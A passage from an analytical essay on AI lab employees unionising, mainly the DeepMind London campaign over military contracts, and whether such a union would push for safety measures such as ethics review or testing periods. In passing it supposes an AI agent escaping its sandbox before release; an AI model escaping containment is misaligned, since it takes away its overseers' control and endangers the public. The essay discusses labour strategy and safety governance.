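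Automation gives engineers a reason to organise but gradually reduces their power to act. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they should unionise before companies can say that software could replace them. Alexander thinks self-improving AI could start making lab researchers obsolete as early as 2027. If AI agents can continue most of a striking team's work, a strike may have little effect on the lab. A protest over automation could also end in a pay deal, because researchers worried about their jobs might accept a large payment for being replaced. Those worried about the technology would still want its development to slow down.

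High pay makes a strike easier but also more expensive. A researcher with savings can go without a salary for months, unlike a contractor, but she also owns shares in the company. Ruth's 40,000 vested and unvested shares are worth $6 million at today's price. If a strike lowered the price by 10%, she would lose $600,000, probably more than her lost salary.

Founders can also command more loyalty than a union. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people at Anthropic are "Dario-pilled", meaning they trust Dario Amodei and his mission almost blindly, though some there were interested in organising, partly over how the company is governed. A rival's opinion deserves some scepticism, but the largest joint threat by AI engineers so far, at OpenAI in 2023, was an attempt to bring back a chief executive.

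DeepMind may already have made a concession, in response to bad publicity rather than a strike. Steinhorn reports that after Liguori published her contract, the company began looking at how to change the lifetime non-disparagement clauses in existing contracts. Staff thought the publicity had also made management more timid towards the union.

### Would a union formed over military work press for safety?

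The DeepMind campaign is mainly about how governments use AI, and its organisers don't all see dangerous models as the same kind of problem. According to HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, Liguori said that the danger lies in "a specific human choice" to use AI without limits, and that attention to "rogue" models lets company leaders escape responsibility. If an agent escaped its sandbox, a union led by people who agree with her might put little effort into delaying the release.

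But the tools they are asking for could serve both purposes. An independent ethics body that could examine a military contract could also examine a failed safety test, if its rules allowed it and Google had to act on its findings. A right to refuse work on moral grounds would help Ruth if it covered her objection to the release, but if the lab could give the job to someone else, the right would protect only her conscience.

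Recognition would also change who decides the union's goals. Its members are now volunteers with strong opinions about the military. A recognised union would have to represent all 1,200 people in the London office, many of whom may care more about pay or job security. British law would also push the union towards those concerns, because it would require Google to bargain over pay, hours and holidays but nothing else. A DeepMind union could then split between reformers and ordinary members, as Meiksins thought the American engineers' movement did.

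Unions in other dangerous industries have not always wanted stricter rules. The United Auto Workers sided for years with American carmakers against tighter fuel-economy standards because its members feared for their jobs. Pilots' unions have campaigned for limits on crews' flying hours, which protect passengers and give pilots more rest. An AI lab's staff could similarly demand a minimum testing period before each release, since it would spare them from working every weekend before a launch. A rule that let an outside auditor stop the release would offer them less and could reduce the value of their shares.

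One of the DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that American colleagues worry more about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts, and that this worry might be enough to start a union movement in the United States. Members of such a union would want safety oversight from the start, but under American law the union would have more trouble showing that its main demand was about their working conditions.
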